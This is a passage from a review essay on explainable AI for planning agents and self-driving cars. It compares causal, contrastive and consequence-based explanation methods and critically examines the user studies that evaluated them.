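A weather variable that has no effect on the robot would score 0 if added to this example, because changing it never changes the action, whatever the battery level.

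The score depends on the range of values the researcher allows. If the battery could hold anything from 2 to 10 units, six of the nine values would change the action and the score would rise to 0.67, even though the robot and its situation are the same. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, the journal version of this work, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) describe several variants of the algorithm. One doesn't divide by the number of possible values, which favours variables that can take many values. They see no reason from first principles to prefer any one variant.

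In the worst case, each additional state factor multiplies the work of computing exact scores by at least four, so the algorithm samples changes at random for larger problems. Nashed and colleagues show that this sampled version would estimate the Shapley value, which SHAP uses, if it didn't divide by 1 + β. Unlike SHAP, it can also score several variables together. They compared the scores with Shapley values in 60 random states from each of four tasks, including a lunar lander and a highway, and found that the top-ranked variables differed by roughly 10–20%. An explanation based on MeanRESP therefore often names much the same state factors as one based on Shapley values, which aren't meant to identify causes.

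### Four kinds of content

The same framework can produce explanations from four parts of the decision process. For the delivery robot, they might complete the sentence "The robot headed for the charger because …" as follows:

| Content | Possible ending |
|---|---|
| State factors | the battery holds 3 units and the goal is 5 steps away |
| Rewards | delivery earns 10 points and running out loses 10 |
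| Transitions | every step is certain to use one unit of battery |
| Future values | the battery will be full after two steps |

Nashed and Goldman tried all four on a robot in a small grid with four goals and places for repairs. In one scenario, the robot is two steps from breaking down. It turns left because it would break down before reaching a goal worth 90 points if it headed straight there. MeanRESP gives the time to failure the highest score, 0.85, ahead of the robot's position (0.68) and the type of square it stands on (0.60).

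In another pair of scenarios, an explanation by rewards reveals a mistake in how the rewards were designed. When each repair loses the robot a point, the rewards at two of the goals, one of them worth 80 points, cause it to turn left. When each repair earns 2 points instead, the robot still turns left, but the 80-point reward is no longer a cause. The robot now plans to be repaired over and over and never to visit that goal. State factors alone might not have exposed this mistake.

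The fourth kind of explanation is causal in a looser sense. It is based on the future states that contribute most to the current state's value. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and to a state worth 60 with probability 0.4, with no immediate reward or discounting. The two states contribute 6 and 24 to a total of 30, so the less likely state accounts for 80% of the value. The algorithm keeps the most influential states at each future step and builds the explanation from the features they share.

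Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that this search uses a heuristic instead of the formal definition of a cause. A state's value follows from the rewards and probabilities, so changing the value directly would contradict the equation that defines it.

### Three older rules

For comparison, Nashed and Goldman chose three heuristic methods, each of which draws on one kind of content.

Elizalde and colleagues (2009) also change one state factor at a time, but they measure how much the state's value changes. This can pick out a factor that doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the delivery robot's parcel were an express parcel worth 20 points instead of 10. With 3 units of battery, this change would raise the state's value from 2 to 12, while a battery of 5 units would raise it only to 5. By this rule, the type of parcel matters more than the battery, yet the robot takes the charger route with either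 parcel, so MeanRESP would give the parcel a score of 0.

The method of Khan and colleagues, which counts expected visits to rewarded situations, supplied the explanations by rewards.

Wang and colleagues (2016) designed their method to explain agents that cannot observe everything and must hold beliefs about the rest. Its explanations give the likelihood of different events or beliefs, such as a 90% chance that the charger is free. In this study, the method supplied the transition-based explanations. An ordinary Markov decision process controlled the car and had no hidden state to hold beliefs about, so the study applied the method outside its intended setting. Nashed and colleagues say they modified both this method and Khan's as little as possible.

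The study included no older method for future values, although Nashed and Goldman cite one, by Pouget and colleagues (2020). Nashed and Goldman also left out action influence models, the only other method they classify as causal in their overview.

### Seven sentences to put in order

The 189 participants came from the United States and Canada through Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. Each watched three short clips of a car changing lanes and speed on a simulated highway. After each clip, they saw seven explanations of what the car had just done, in random order, and ranked them without ties by "how well you feel they would help someone understand" the car's behaviour.

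Every explanation had the form "The car [did this] because [reason 1], …, [reason N]". Even the methods that make no causal claim got the word "because", which kept the wording from favouring the causal ones. The researchers combined the rankings into this order:

| Place | Explanation | Content | How the method selected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (tied) | Causal state factors | Current state | MeanRESP |
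| 1–2 (tied) | Causal future values | Future states | Search for influential states |
| 3 | Elizalde | Current state | Effect on the state's value |
| 4–5 (tied) | Causal rewards | Rewards | MeanRESP |
| 4–5 (tied) | Causal transitions | Probabilities | MeanRESP |
| 6 | Khan | Rewards | Expected visits to extreme rewards |
| 7 | Wang | Probabilities | Likelihood of events |

Participants preferred the causal explanation whenever two explanations had the same kind of content. They preferred the causal explanation based on state factors to Elizalde's, the one based on rewards to Khan's, and the one based on transitions to Wang's. These matched comparisons are more informative than a single comparison between a causal and a feature-based explanation, because a general liking for state factors or dislike of probabilities can't explain these preferences.

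The ranking also reflects what the explanations describe. The top three describe the traffic, now or in the near future, while the bottom four describe rewards and probabilities. Nashed and colleagues point out that explanations by future values also use state factors, but from a later moment. Elizalde's rule can pick out a feature that did not affect the car's choice, yet people preferred its sentences to those about rewards and transitions that MeanRESP had identified as causes. This may be because a passenger can see another car ahead but not the points that a planner assigns to a lane.

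A separate analysis compared the four kinds of content and put state factors first, future values second, and rewards and transitions joint last. It scored each kind of content by the best rank each participant gave to an explanation of that kind. State factors, rewards and transitions had two explanations each, while future values had only one. If people ranked at random, the better of two explanations would have an average rank of 2.7 and a single one would average 4. State factors may therefore have ranked above future values because they had two explanations, especially since the causal explanations based on state factors and future values tied in the main ranking.

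### One reason against three

Nashed and Goldman believe that participants preferred the causal explanations because they were relevant in every clip, whereas the heuristics sometimes failed. Their example is a car that moves to the right. The heuristic explanation gives only one reason, that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation also includes that a collision in that lane was an estimated 2 seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

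The second explanation is better, but it includes all of the first and is more than twice as long, at 33 words to 15. Someone who prefers it may just want more reasons. Elizalde's rule ranks all the state factors, so the researchers could have used its top three to give both methods the same number of reasons. Without that, the study can't show how much of the preference is due to better selection and how much to length.

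The ranking also can't show that the causal explanations helped anyone. Participants judged whether a sentence would help "someone" understand, but nobody asked them to predict the car's next move, as Madumal and colleagues asked participants to do with their StarCraft agent. Nashed and colleagues left tests of people's internal models of the planner for future work. In the example, knowing that the car changes lanes when a collision is 2 seconds away could well improve people's predictions, but a long, sensible-sounding sentence could rank first without improving them.

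The statistics also have a problem. The researchers compared each of the 21 pairs of explanations with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. To correct for running 21 tests, they required a p-value below 0.0024 (0.05 divided by 21). Both the 2022 paper and the journal version give the starting threshold as 0.5, evidently a misprint. They report p-values below 0.0001 for the order.

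The test assumes independent samples, and these ranks aren't independent. Each person's seven ranks always add up to 28, so moving one explanation up pushes others down, and each person ranked explanations for three clips. A test for paired or repeated rankings would have suited the design better. Such a test may well give the same order for the clearly separated explanations, but the exact p-values are not very reliable, and the ties mean only that the researchers found no difference.

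The study also tested each method on only three clips. More participants would give a more precise ranking of these sentences, but researchers would need more driving situations to find out whether the methods differ in general. The preferences did hold across gender, age, use of technology and how often people drove.

### Passengers and drivers

Nashed and Goldman published a short account of the ranking study at a 2023 conference. The 2025 journal version adds an experiment with roughly 200 people to test whether the best content for an explanation depends on the observer's role. The researchers told one group that they were passengers with no control over the car. The other group acted as drivers who could signal at any time that they wanted to take over. After each clip, participants read one explanation and used five-point scales to rate how it affected their trust and understanding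 and how necessary it was.

Drivers and passengers differed significantly only in their ratings of explanations by future values (p = 0.005, with a threshold of 0.0125 for four tests). For rewards, the p-value was 0.06. The test compares the whole distribution of ratings, so a significant result may not mean that one group gave higher ratings than the other. It also pools the answers about trust, understanding and necessity, so it's hard to tell what the two groups saw differently in these explanations.

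The three ratings were correlated, with coefficients of 0.64 to 0.69. People who felt they understood the car better also tended to trust it more, though an explanation could improve understanding without increasing trust as much. Nashed and colleagues note that self-reported trust is a weak measure and that their simulation was not very realistic. All the explanations in this experiment came from their own framework, so the experiment provides no evidence for comparing the framework with heuristics.

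### Rewinding the traffic

Much of a car's behavior on a real road is a response to other drivers. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a structural causal model of such a scene can become too large and would need frequent recomputing. Their method, CEMA, instead finds causes by simulation and needs only a model that can generate plausible continuations of the scene.

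To explain a lane change, CEMA rewinds the scene to a moment before it and runs the traffic forward 100 times. In each run, the other vehicles get goals and routes drawn at random from those that the car's planner considers possible, and the planner chooses the car's own route. The car changes lanes in some runs and not in others. CEMA then compares the two sets in two ways:

- To find the purpose of the lane change, it takes the average reward in runs with the lane change and subtracts the average in runs without it. It does this separately for travel time, collisions and the other sources of reward.
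- To find the outside causes, it fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, which predicts from the vehicles' behaviour whether the car changes lanes. The behaviours with the largest weights count as the most important causes.

The second comparison follows a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas. They propose that people imagine alternatives close to what really happened and pick as the cause whatever correlates most strongly with the outcome.

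In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right. When asked why the car will change lanes, CEMA answers that this will decrease the time to the goal. When asked why the lane change will save time, it answers that the other vehicle will be slower. CEMA can also answer questions that include a foil, such as "Why aren't you going straight?", to which it replies that going straight would increase the time to the goal. A template turns the selected causes into sentences, and the researchers translated each question into a machine-readable form by hand.

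Gyevnar and colleagues compared the causes CEMA selected with expert explanations of four scenarios and found that the two agreed. CEMA still found the same main causes when the first scenario had 20 vehicles and 180 features to choose from, most of them irrelevant.

### People's own explanations as the comparison

For a baseline, Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 participants to watch animated scenarios and explain the self-driving car's behaviour in their own words. This produced 408 explanations of the four scenarios. They removed 26 empty or useless ones, chose 25 per scenario from those with high quality ratings, and corrected obvious typing errors. They had also tried an early version of ChatGPT, but its answers were inconsistent and only sometimes correct. Anyone repeating the study now would have a much stronger automatic baseline.

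Another 200 people rated explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they explained the car's actions. Each person saw two scenarios, with ten explanations for each, drawn from a pool of 5 generated by CEMA and 25 written by people. For half of the participants, CEMA's explanations were in bold type, with a note that they came from the car.

With this label, human explanations scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's, a difference the researchers report as not significant (p = 0.21). The standard error was 0.08, and an estimate twice its standard error normally has a p-value near 0.05, so one of these figures may be wrong. Without the label, human explanations scored 0.22 points lower, a significant difference. The label therefore did not help CEMA, and people liked CEMA's explanations at least as much as good explanations by other non-experts.

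Ratings differed far more between individual explanations than between those written by people and those written by a program. In the first scenario, the average ratings of the 30 explanations ranged from 1.80 to 4.11, and in the second from 1.54 to 3.85.

The comparison also provides little evidence about causal selection itself. People asked to explain why a car acted as it did will usually mention its goal and the other vehicles, the same kind of content that CEMA selects. Testing whether CEMA selects better causes than a simpler method would have required an automatic baseline with the same features and sentence templates, like the one in Nashed and Goldman's study. Like theirs, this study did not test whether participants could predict what the car would do.

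The study measured trust in self-driving cars with nine questions. Half of the participants answered them before seeing any explanations and half afterwards. Those who answered afterwards gave ratings 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale, a small but significant difference. They had read a mixture of explanations by CEMA and by people, so the increase can't be attributed to CEMA.

The researchers nevertheless suggest that CEMA's explanations may increase trust more than human ones, because participants who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted self-driving cars more, while ratings of human explanations showed no such link. Trust may equally well have come first, since people who already like self-driving cars may rate a car's explanation of its own decisions more highly. Some participants in the analysis answered the trust questions before reading any explanations, so the explanations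 can't have affected their answers.

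## Contrastive against complete explanations of the same behaviour

Participants in Nashed and Goldman's driving study ranked seven explanations of a manoeuvre, none of which named an alternative action. To find out what a contrast adds, researchers have to explain the same behaviour with and without one. Narayanan and colleagues did this for whole policies in 2022, and the contrastive explanations were never significantly better. Winikoff did it for single actions in 2026, and people trusted the agent more after contrastive explanations than after full ones.

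### What a contrast saves and what it costs

Someone who asks why a thing happened usually expected something else (the foil), so the answer only has to cover the difference between the two. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* summarises the philosopher Peter Lipton's view that contrastive explanations are, for this reason, generally easier to produce than complete ones. They should also be easier to read, because they don't repeat what the person already knows. If someone asks why the delivery robot went by the charger rather than straight to the goal, the answer can leave out that the robot has a parcel to deliver. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, add that the foil reveals what the person has misunderstood, so an explanation can address the mistake directly.

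A contrastive explanation requires the reader to remember the foil, and it may not be much shorter than the complete one. The complete rule for the robot at the depot is a decision tree with one question and two answers. If the robot has 5 or more units, it goes direct; otherwise it goes by the charger. A contrast with the older robot, which always goes direct, only changes the first answer to "do the same as the old robot", so the tree is just as large. The contrast would shorten the explanation more if the old robot chose among several routes by weather and time of day, because "the same as the old robot" would replace all those branches, but the reader would also find the old robot's rule harder to remember.

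### Alice, Bob and a maze

Narayanan and colleagues tested this trade-off in a 20-by-20 maze with some blocked squares. The foil was a player called Alice, who moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if that move is blocked. Participants memorised her policy and had to answer five practice questions about it correctly. Halfway through the contrastive questions, 98% of them still remembered it.

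The policies to be explained belonged to another player, Bob. The researchers built them by combining random conditions on his position with random moves, rather than by training him. They then fitted decision trees that reproduced these policies in at least 99% of test states, so fidelity was not a problem. But because Bob had no goal, participants could not work out his moves from what he was trying to achieve.

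Every branch of a complete tree ended in a move, while some branches of a contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice". Small trees were 3 levels deep with 4 or 5 end points, and large ones were 5 levels deep with 9 or 10. The researchers chose policies that covered all four combinations of complete and contrastive tree size, so they could compare the formats at equal length and test whether the shorter explanation always did better.

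Each participant answered four questions with each format. For each question, they saw Bob's square and the tree, and picked his next move from five options. The tree stayed on the screen, so the task measured how easily people could use an explanation, whereas Madumal and colleagues had tested what people remembered from explanations. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and made response time their main measure because they expected few errors.

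Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice. The exclusions probably removed the people who found decision trees hardest, and the researchers warn that the results may not hold for the general population. They also dropped 8 of the remaining 51 people's 204 pairs of answers because one answer in each pair had taken more than two minutes.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Felt easier | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
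|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete (p = 0.002) | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete (p = 0.004) | Complete (p = 0.011) | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete (p = 0.00007) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) | 84% | 92% |

When the complete tree was the same size or smaller, it won on speed, on perceived difficulty or on both. More people also answered correctly with it, although none of the differences in accuracy is significant. (The main text prints the p-value for two large trees as 0.007. The appendix has 0.00007, which fits the test statistic.)

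Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice in mind slowed people down, but one of their own tests gives this little support. The appendix reports a p-value of 0.60 for "contrast reference impact". If this test compares questions that ended at "same as Alice" with questions that ended at a move, as the label suggests, then looking up Alice's move took no measurable extra time. Perhaps a tree with two kinds of end point is harder to read. The appendix also reports a clear effect of size for contrastive trees (p = 0.000004) and a weak one for complete trees (p = 0.048, not significant after correction for 16 tests), so size seems to matter more when the explanation refers to something outside itself.

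### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

The bottom row of the table matters most in practice, because the purpose of a contrastive explanation is to be shorter. About 50 pairs of answers are too few to establish that complete explanations are "never worse", as Narayanan and colleagues conclude.

Of 50 people, 46 predicted Bob's move correctly with the small contrastive tree and 42 with the large complete tree. The reported test implies that 6 people were right only with the contrastive tree and 2 only with the complete one. A rough 95% interval calculated from these counts runs from a 3-percentage-point advantage for the complete tree to a 19-point advantage for the contrastive one. The interval includes a 10-point advantage for the contrastive tree, which would be well worth having.

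To show that two formats are equally good, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, then collect enough answers for the whole interval to fall within that margin. For a margin of 5 points, this experiment would have needed roughly 250 pairs of answers, even if the observed difference had been zero.

The study also covered a narrow range. A tree with ten end points fits on a screen, and Narayanan and colleagues expect contrasts to compare more favourably when the complete explanation is too large to follow. The choice of foil may also have put contrasts at a disadvantage. Participants had learned the foil, Alice's policy, only minutes earlier. In practice, as the researchers point out, the foil could be what the user would have done without the agent, so the user would not have to memorise it.

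### Six reasons for fetching a card

Winikoff's agents act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and they store what they can do in a goal-plan tree. Some goals in this tree branch into steps, all of which the agent must carry out, and others branch into alternatives, from which it picks one.

In his example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Better coffee is available in the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is there. A shop sells good coffee. The agent takes its own card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee. When asked why it took its own card, it can give six reasons. The middle column of the table shows which reasons remain if the questioner adds "instead of a colleague's card". The right-hand column shows the result of the same rules for another foil, "instead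 of going to the shop".

| Reason | Foil: colleague's card | Foil: shop |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Removed | Kept |
| It had its own card | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Removed | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office | Removed | Kept |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Removed | Kept |

The method finds the point in the tree where the paths to the action and the foil separate. It keeps the choice made at that point and everything below it on the agent's path, and removes the goals and conditions above it. Both cards serve the goal of kitchen coffee, so contrasting them removes the reasons for choosing the kitchen. The shop is an alternative to the kitchen itself, so the paths separate at the top of the tree and nothing is removed.

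Two of the six reasons, Ann's absence and the preference for one card over another, are irrelevant to the choice between kitchen and shop. The filter keeps them because it selects reasons by their position in the tree. Without a stated foil, the method would keep all six reasons here. Most of the reduction therefore depends on someone stating a foil close to the action.

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are in general, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and explained every action in them against every valid foil. As the full explanations grew beyond about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) presents an algorithm that tells people how two robot plans differ, and reports that a robot would need less time to communicate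 its narratives than those of a baseline. That evaluation used only computed measures, with a user study planned, whereas Winikoff also tested his explanations on people.

### Pancakes and rescue drones

Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. After each scenario, one group saw a full explanation, one saw a contrastive explanation and one saw none. At the end, all participants compared the full and contrastive versions side by side. Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104, about 35 per group. He removed 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers to a short and a long set of trust questions disagreed. Excluding people based on their trust answers is a little risky in a study with trust as a main outcome.

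Trust was higher with contrastive than with full explanations, for both the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042). These are the median scores on a five-point scale:

| Group | Pancake robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| No explanation | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full explanation | 3.0 | 3.17 |

(A later passage of the paper gives the two medians for full explanations the other way round.) Neither contrastive nor full explanations differed significantly from no explanation. The group with full explanations was twice as far below the group with none as the contrastive group was above it, so full explanations may have done more harm than contrastive ones did good.

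Participants also said whether they thought the system had done what it should. In two scenarios, the contrastive group was more convinced of this than the full group (p = 0.005 and 0.040). In two others, people who had read a full explanation were less convinced than people who had read no explanation (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put people off. The contrastive group felt it understood the system better than the full group did in only one scenario (p = 0.041), and the two groups did not differ in their ratings of the explanations' quality or level of detail.

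Several of these results, with p-values of 0.040 to 0.042, would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the two systems or six scenarios. Only the higher trust in the pancake robot and the greater confidence in its first action would remain significant.

The wording of the explanations raises further doubts. In the first scenario, the robot takes ingredients from a cupboard. Its full explanation gives five reasons: it has not collected the ingredients, it has not collected everything it needs, it wants to collect everything it needs, it wants to make pancakes, and all the ingredients are at home. The contrastive explanation gives only the last. Readers may have disliked the repetition, and if so, any sensible shortening would have helped. In two drone scenarios, the full explanation also mentions a task to guide a responder, apparently by mistake, since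 the request was to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions leave this task out, and that alone could have made the drone seem more trustworthy.

Only two of the six contrastive explanations name their foil. In the other four, participants read a shorter list of reasons without learning what the agent had been compared with. The study therefore mainly tested whether people respond better to reasons selected using a foil, and only to a small extent whether an explicit comparison helps them.

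### Why the two experiments point in different directions

In the maze, the contrast replaced part of the answer with a reference to another policy. Participants could not predict Bob's move from "same as Alice" until they had worked out Alice's. In Winikoff's study, the contrast only removed text, and participants had nothing to look up or remember. His contrastive explanations were shorter than the full ones in every scenario. The closest match in the maze study is the comparison of a small contrastive tree with a large complete one. Of the four comparisons, it was the only one in which participants did not do worse with the contrastive format. These results are consistent with the idea that shorter explanations help people and references to something else hinder them.

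The studies also measured different outcomes. Narayanan and colleagues measured how quickly, easily and accurately people used an explanation of a policy to predict an action. Winikoff measured trust, belief that an action was correct and the feeling of having understood it. He set no prediction task, so his participants may have trusted the robot more without predicting its actions any better. And since he treats both systems as trustworthy, we can't tell from the study whether a contrastive explanation would also have raised trust in a less trustworthy agent.

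### Contrasts that come with extra reasons

Two other experiments seem to favour contrasts more strongly, but in both, the contrastive explanations also contained more information. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, showed 100 people a robot's routes on three maps, with seven kinds of explanation for each. The plain version said that the robot moves east at a certain square. Others added that this leads to the shortest or most flexible route. People rated these as easier to understand, so the difference in ratings is between giving a reason and giving none. The method had calculated that going east would take about 5.7 steps on average and going south about 9.7, but the text did not mention south.

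The version Chen and colleagues called contrastive combined both reasons and left out squares where the choice hardly mattered. In their results, it did not improve understanding as they had expected, and they suggest this may be partly because it left out some steps. They still conclude that contrastive explanations can improve understanding.

Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, comes closer to isolating the contrast. In four groups, 101 people looked at picture sequences of a self-driving car in 24 situations, with one type of caption per group. "Why" captions gave reasons for what the car did, and "why not" captions gave reasons for what it did not do, such as why it could not continue. The third group read what would happen if the car acted in a certain way, and the fourth read only what it was doing. All participants then took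 a 30-question quiz without captions.

The "why not" group averaged 20.2 correct answers and the "why" group 17.8. The "why not" group was significantly better at predicting the car's next action (p = 0.04) and at identifying who had broken a traffic rule (p = 0.007). But people in the "why" group rated their explanations more highly, at 3.83 out of 5 compared with 3.34. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

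*Towards Accountability* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues) presents contrastive explanations as a way to make self-driving cars more accountable. The collision captions don't support that conclusion, because the "why not" version added explanations of why the car was in the right and why it had not reacted in time. It also emphatically stated the traffic rule, which makes it easier for readers to say who broke it.

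In two kinds of situation, however, the templates for both captions specified nearly the same content. The "why not" group did much better than the "why" group in encounters with emergency vehicles (p < 0.001), but the type of caption made no significant difference in ordinary traffic. These results are the best evidence from driving that naming the action not taken can help by itself, perhaps most when the car does something that would normally be wrong. They come from hand-written captions and groups of 24 and 27 people.

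### When the observer expected something else

A contrastive explanation can be true and still answer the wrong question. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton supposedly replied that that was where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives a similar example: Elmo drinks water because he is thirsty, which explains why he drank something but not why he chose water over tea. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) makes the general point that causes that explain a fact against one foil usually won't explain it against another. A complete explanation is safer in this respect, because the reason the observer needs is somewhere in it.

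Defenders of contrast can therefore reply that bad results come from badly chosen foils. Winikoff uses this to explain why preferences in his study depended on the scenario. People preferred the contrastive version in the first two scenarios and the full version in the next two, with no significant preference in the last two. In the third scenario, the robot explains that it turns a pancake with a spatula "because I have a spatula". The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, so the explanation leaves out that the first side was done, which is what people needed to know if they wondered why the robot turned the pancake at that moment.

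The same account fits the fourth scenario, perhaps even better. A drone with a low battery has agreed to guide a responder but flies towards a charging station. According to the contrastive explanation, it flew towards the station instead of charging because it was not there yet. Most people would probably ask why it was not flying to the responder, and only the complete explanation includes the reason, which is the low battery.

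A mismatched foil can't account for everything, though. In the same two scenarios, people preferred the full explanation when they saw both versions, but those given a full explanation were less convinced that the system had acted correctly than those given none.

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) describes three ways to deal with an unknown foil. The system can ask the user, predict the foil, or skip the foil and offer the information likely to surprise the user most. Predicting a foil requires an understanding of how people arrive at one. Buçinca and colleagues note that many existing methods use the alternative closest to the actual outcome in the model as the foil.

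*Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested how people infer the alternative behind a "why" question. About 50 people read 15 short stories, such as one in which Sally opens a window, and chose which alternative someone had in mind when asking why. Three other groups judged how likely each alternative had seemed beforehand, how close it was to what happened, and whether it could have happened instead. The share of people who chose an alternative correlated at 0.58 with its prior likelihood, 0.62 with its closeness and 0.82 with whether it could have happened instead. People seem to look back from the outcome and ask what else could have occurred, so closeness is only a moderate guide to which alternative they choose. The study offered just three alternatives per story, and questions in real conversations leave more open.

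Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B picked the most common human choice in 12 of 15 stories, and GPT-5.2 (2025) did so in 10. The two small models did so in 6 and 5, and guessing would give 5. The models' choices of foil did not reliably follow from their own judgements of what could have happened. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may have to state the foil, and Winikoff gives similar advice for his agents.

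Buçinca and colleagues directly tested how much the right foil helps, though on single decisions. Their participants chose one of seven exercises for fictional people with various goals and levels of fitness. After five questions without help, they answered 14 with advice from a simulated AI system and then five more without help. One group received one-sided explanations that listed everything in favour of the recommended exercise. Three groups received contrastive explanations that covered only the differences from a foil, and a fifth group had no AI. The table shows the share of correct answers in the final test, adjusted for the first one, among the 628 people analysed.

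| Explanation during practice | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the choice a model predicted people would make | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

Only the contrast with a predicted choice beat one-sided explanations significantly (p = 0.02), and its lead over a random foil was marginal. People did not learn most from a contrast with their own choice, the one foil certain to match, which suggests that mismatched foils were not the main obstacle. The design may partly explain this result, because participants in this group who had already chosen the recommended exercise got a one-sided explanation, so the group saw fewer contrasts. The researchers also labelled the predicted foil as the choice of "many people" and always picked an incorrect exercise, so participants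 who saw it learned about common mistakes as well as the exercise in front of them.

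## Explanations that compare the consequences of two actions

One way to explain why the delivery robot didn't go straight to the goal is to work out what would have happened if it had. The maze and pancake experiments contrasted rules or reasons, whereas other methods simulate both courses of action and report how the outcomes differ. People have mostly done better with such explanations than with the baselines, but the baselines usually contained much less information.

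van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, described an early version. Later methods follow much the same steps, which for the robot with 3 units of battery would be:

1. Choose the foil. Here it is the direct route.
2. Simulate both courses from the current state. By the charger, the robot reaches the goal after 8 steps. On the direct route, it stops after 3.
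3. Compare the outcomes. One course includes a recharge and a delivery, the other an empty battery.
4. Put the difference into words or images, for example "By the charger, the robot delivers the parcel. On the direct route, it would stop two steps short of the goal."

### Turning a question into a policy

A question can propose more than one action. In van der Waa and colleagues' example, an agent crosses a grid that contains a forest, traps and a monster. Someone asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method turns the second course into a foil policy by adding a bonus to the action values the agent has learned:

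foil Q(s, a) = learned Q(s, a) + bonus(s, a)

Only the actions in the question get a bonus, which must be large enough to make them look best. For the delivery robot, the charger route is worth 2 and the direct route −13, so the bonus for going direct must exceed 15 points. The bonus is proportional to exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the state in the question and σ is a setting. At a distance of σ, 37% of the bonus is left, and at 3σ almost none, so the simulated agent gradually returns to its own policy.

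(The printed formula for the bonus seems to be wrong. It subtracts the immediate reward of the agent's own action from that of the proposed one, so a proposed action that earns less gets a penalty. The delivery robot loses 1 point on the first step of either route, so its bonus would be zero.)

Grid coordinates and action values would mean little to most people, so the method uses classifiers that recognise concepts such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster" in each simulated state. The explanation lists the outcomes that occur under the agent's policy but not under the foil, and can also list those that occur only under the foil.

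### What 82 people preferred

van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for this grid and asked which one helped them more to understand the agent. Some examples covered only the next action and others the whole policy. Some gave a contrast with the second-best action or policy, while others listed every consequence. Participants then said which properties had influenced their choices. They favoured explanations that addressed the agent's strategy and gave ample information.

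The second preference fits poorly with the idea that a contrast helps by leaving things out, and with Winikoff's finding that people trusted an agent more after the shorter explanation. The grid may be partly responsible. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next move was usually obvious, so an explanation of that move alone could seem trivial. They do not report whether people preferred the contrastive examples to the complete ones. They measured only preferences, and left tests of whether the explanations teach people anything for later work.

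### When the simulation misleads

These explanations require a simulator or a model that predicts what each action will do. If neither is available, van der Waa and colleagues suggest learning a model from the agent's experience. Such a model's errors accumulate over successive steps. If it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, it gets all eight steps of the charger route right only 66% of the time. The foil is even harder to predict, because it may lead to states that the agent has learned to avoid and for which the model has little data. The explanation might then include a disaster that would not happen or leave out one that would.

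Another problem is that van der Waa and colleagues follow only the most probable path, which can hide risks. Suppose a foil has five steps, each with a 10% risk of slipping into a trap. The agent would end up in a trap 41% of the time, but the most probable path has no slips, so the explanation would leave out the reason for avoiding this route. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that the method could use a model of all possible paths instead.

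The result also depends on how long the simulation follows the foil. Suppose the delivery robot has 4 units of battery, and the program forces it to take one step on the direct route before letting it follow its own policy. With 3 units left, the robot would turn round, reach the charger in three steps and deliver the parcel after ten steps in total. It would score 0, only 2 points less than if it had gone to the charger at once. An observer who meant "go all the way to the goal" would get the wrong answer, because that course would score −14 and end without a delivery.

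### Influence predictors

An action's value combines everything the agent expects into one number, so it can't show whether an action looks bad because of a nearby staircase or a long detour. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, recover this information with influence predictors, a method they first posted in 2022. They train one predictor for each source of reward. The predictors learn from the agent's experience but don't affect its choices. Each uses a modified Bellman equation, the rule that relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

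U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′)

Here r includes only the reward from the predictor's own source. Taking the absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so U measures how strong an influence is, regardless of whether it is good or bad. For a staircase that carries a penalty, taking the maximum selects the actions that lead to the staircase fastest, so U measures how close the danger is rather than how likely the agent is to fall. With a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.5, the value used in the first experiment, U is 1 when the agent is one step from the stairs, 0.5 at two steps and 0.25 at three.

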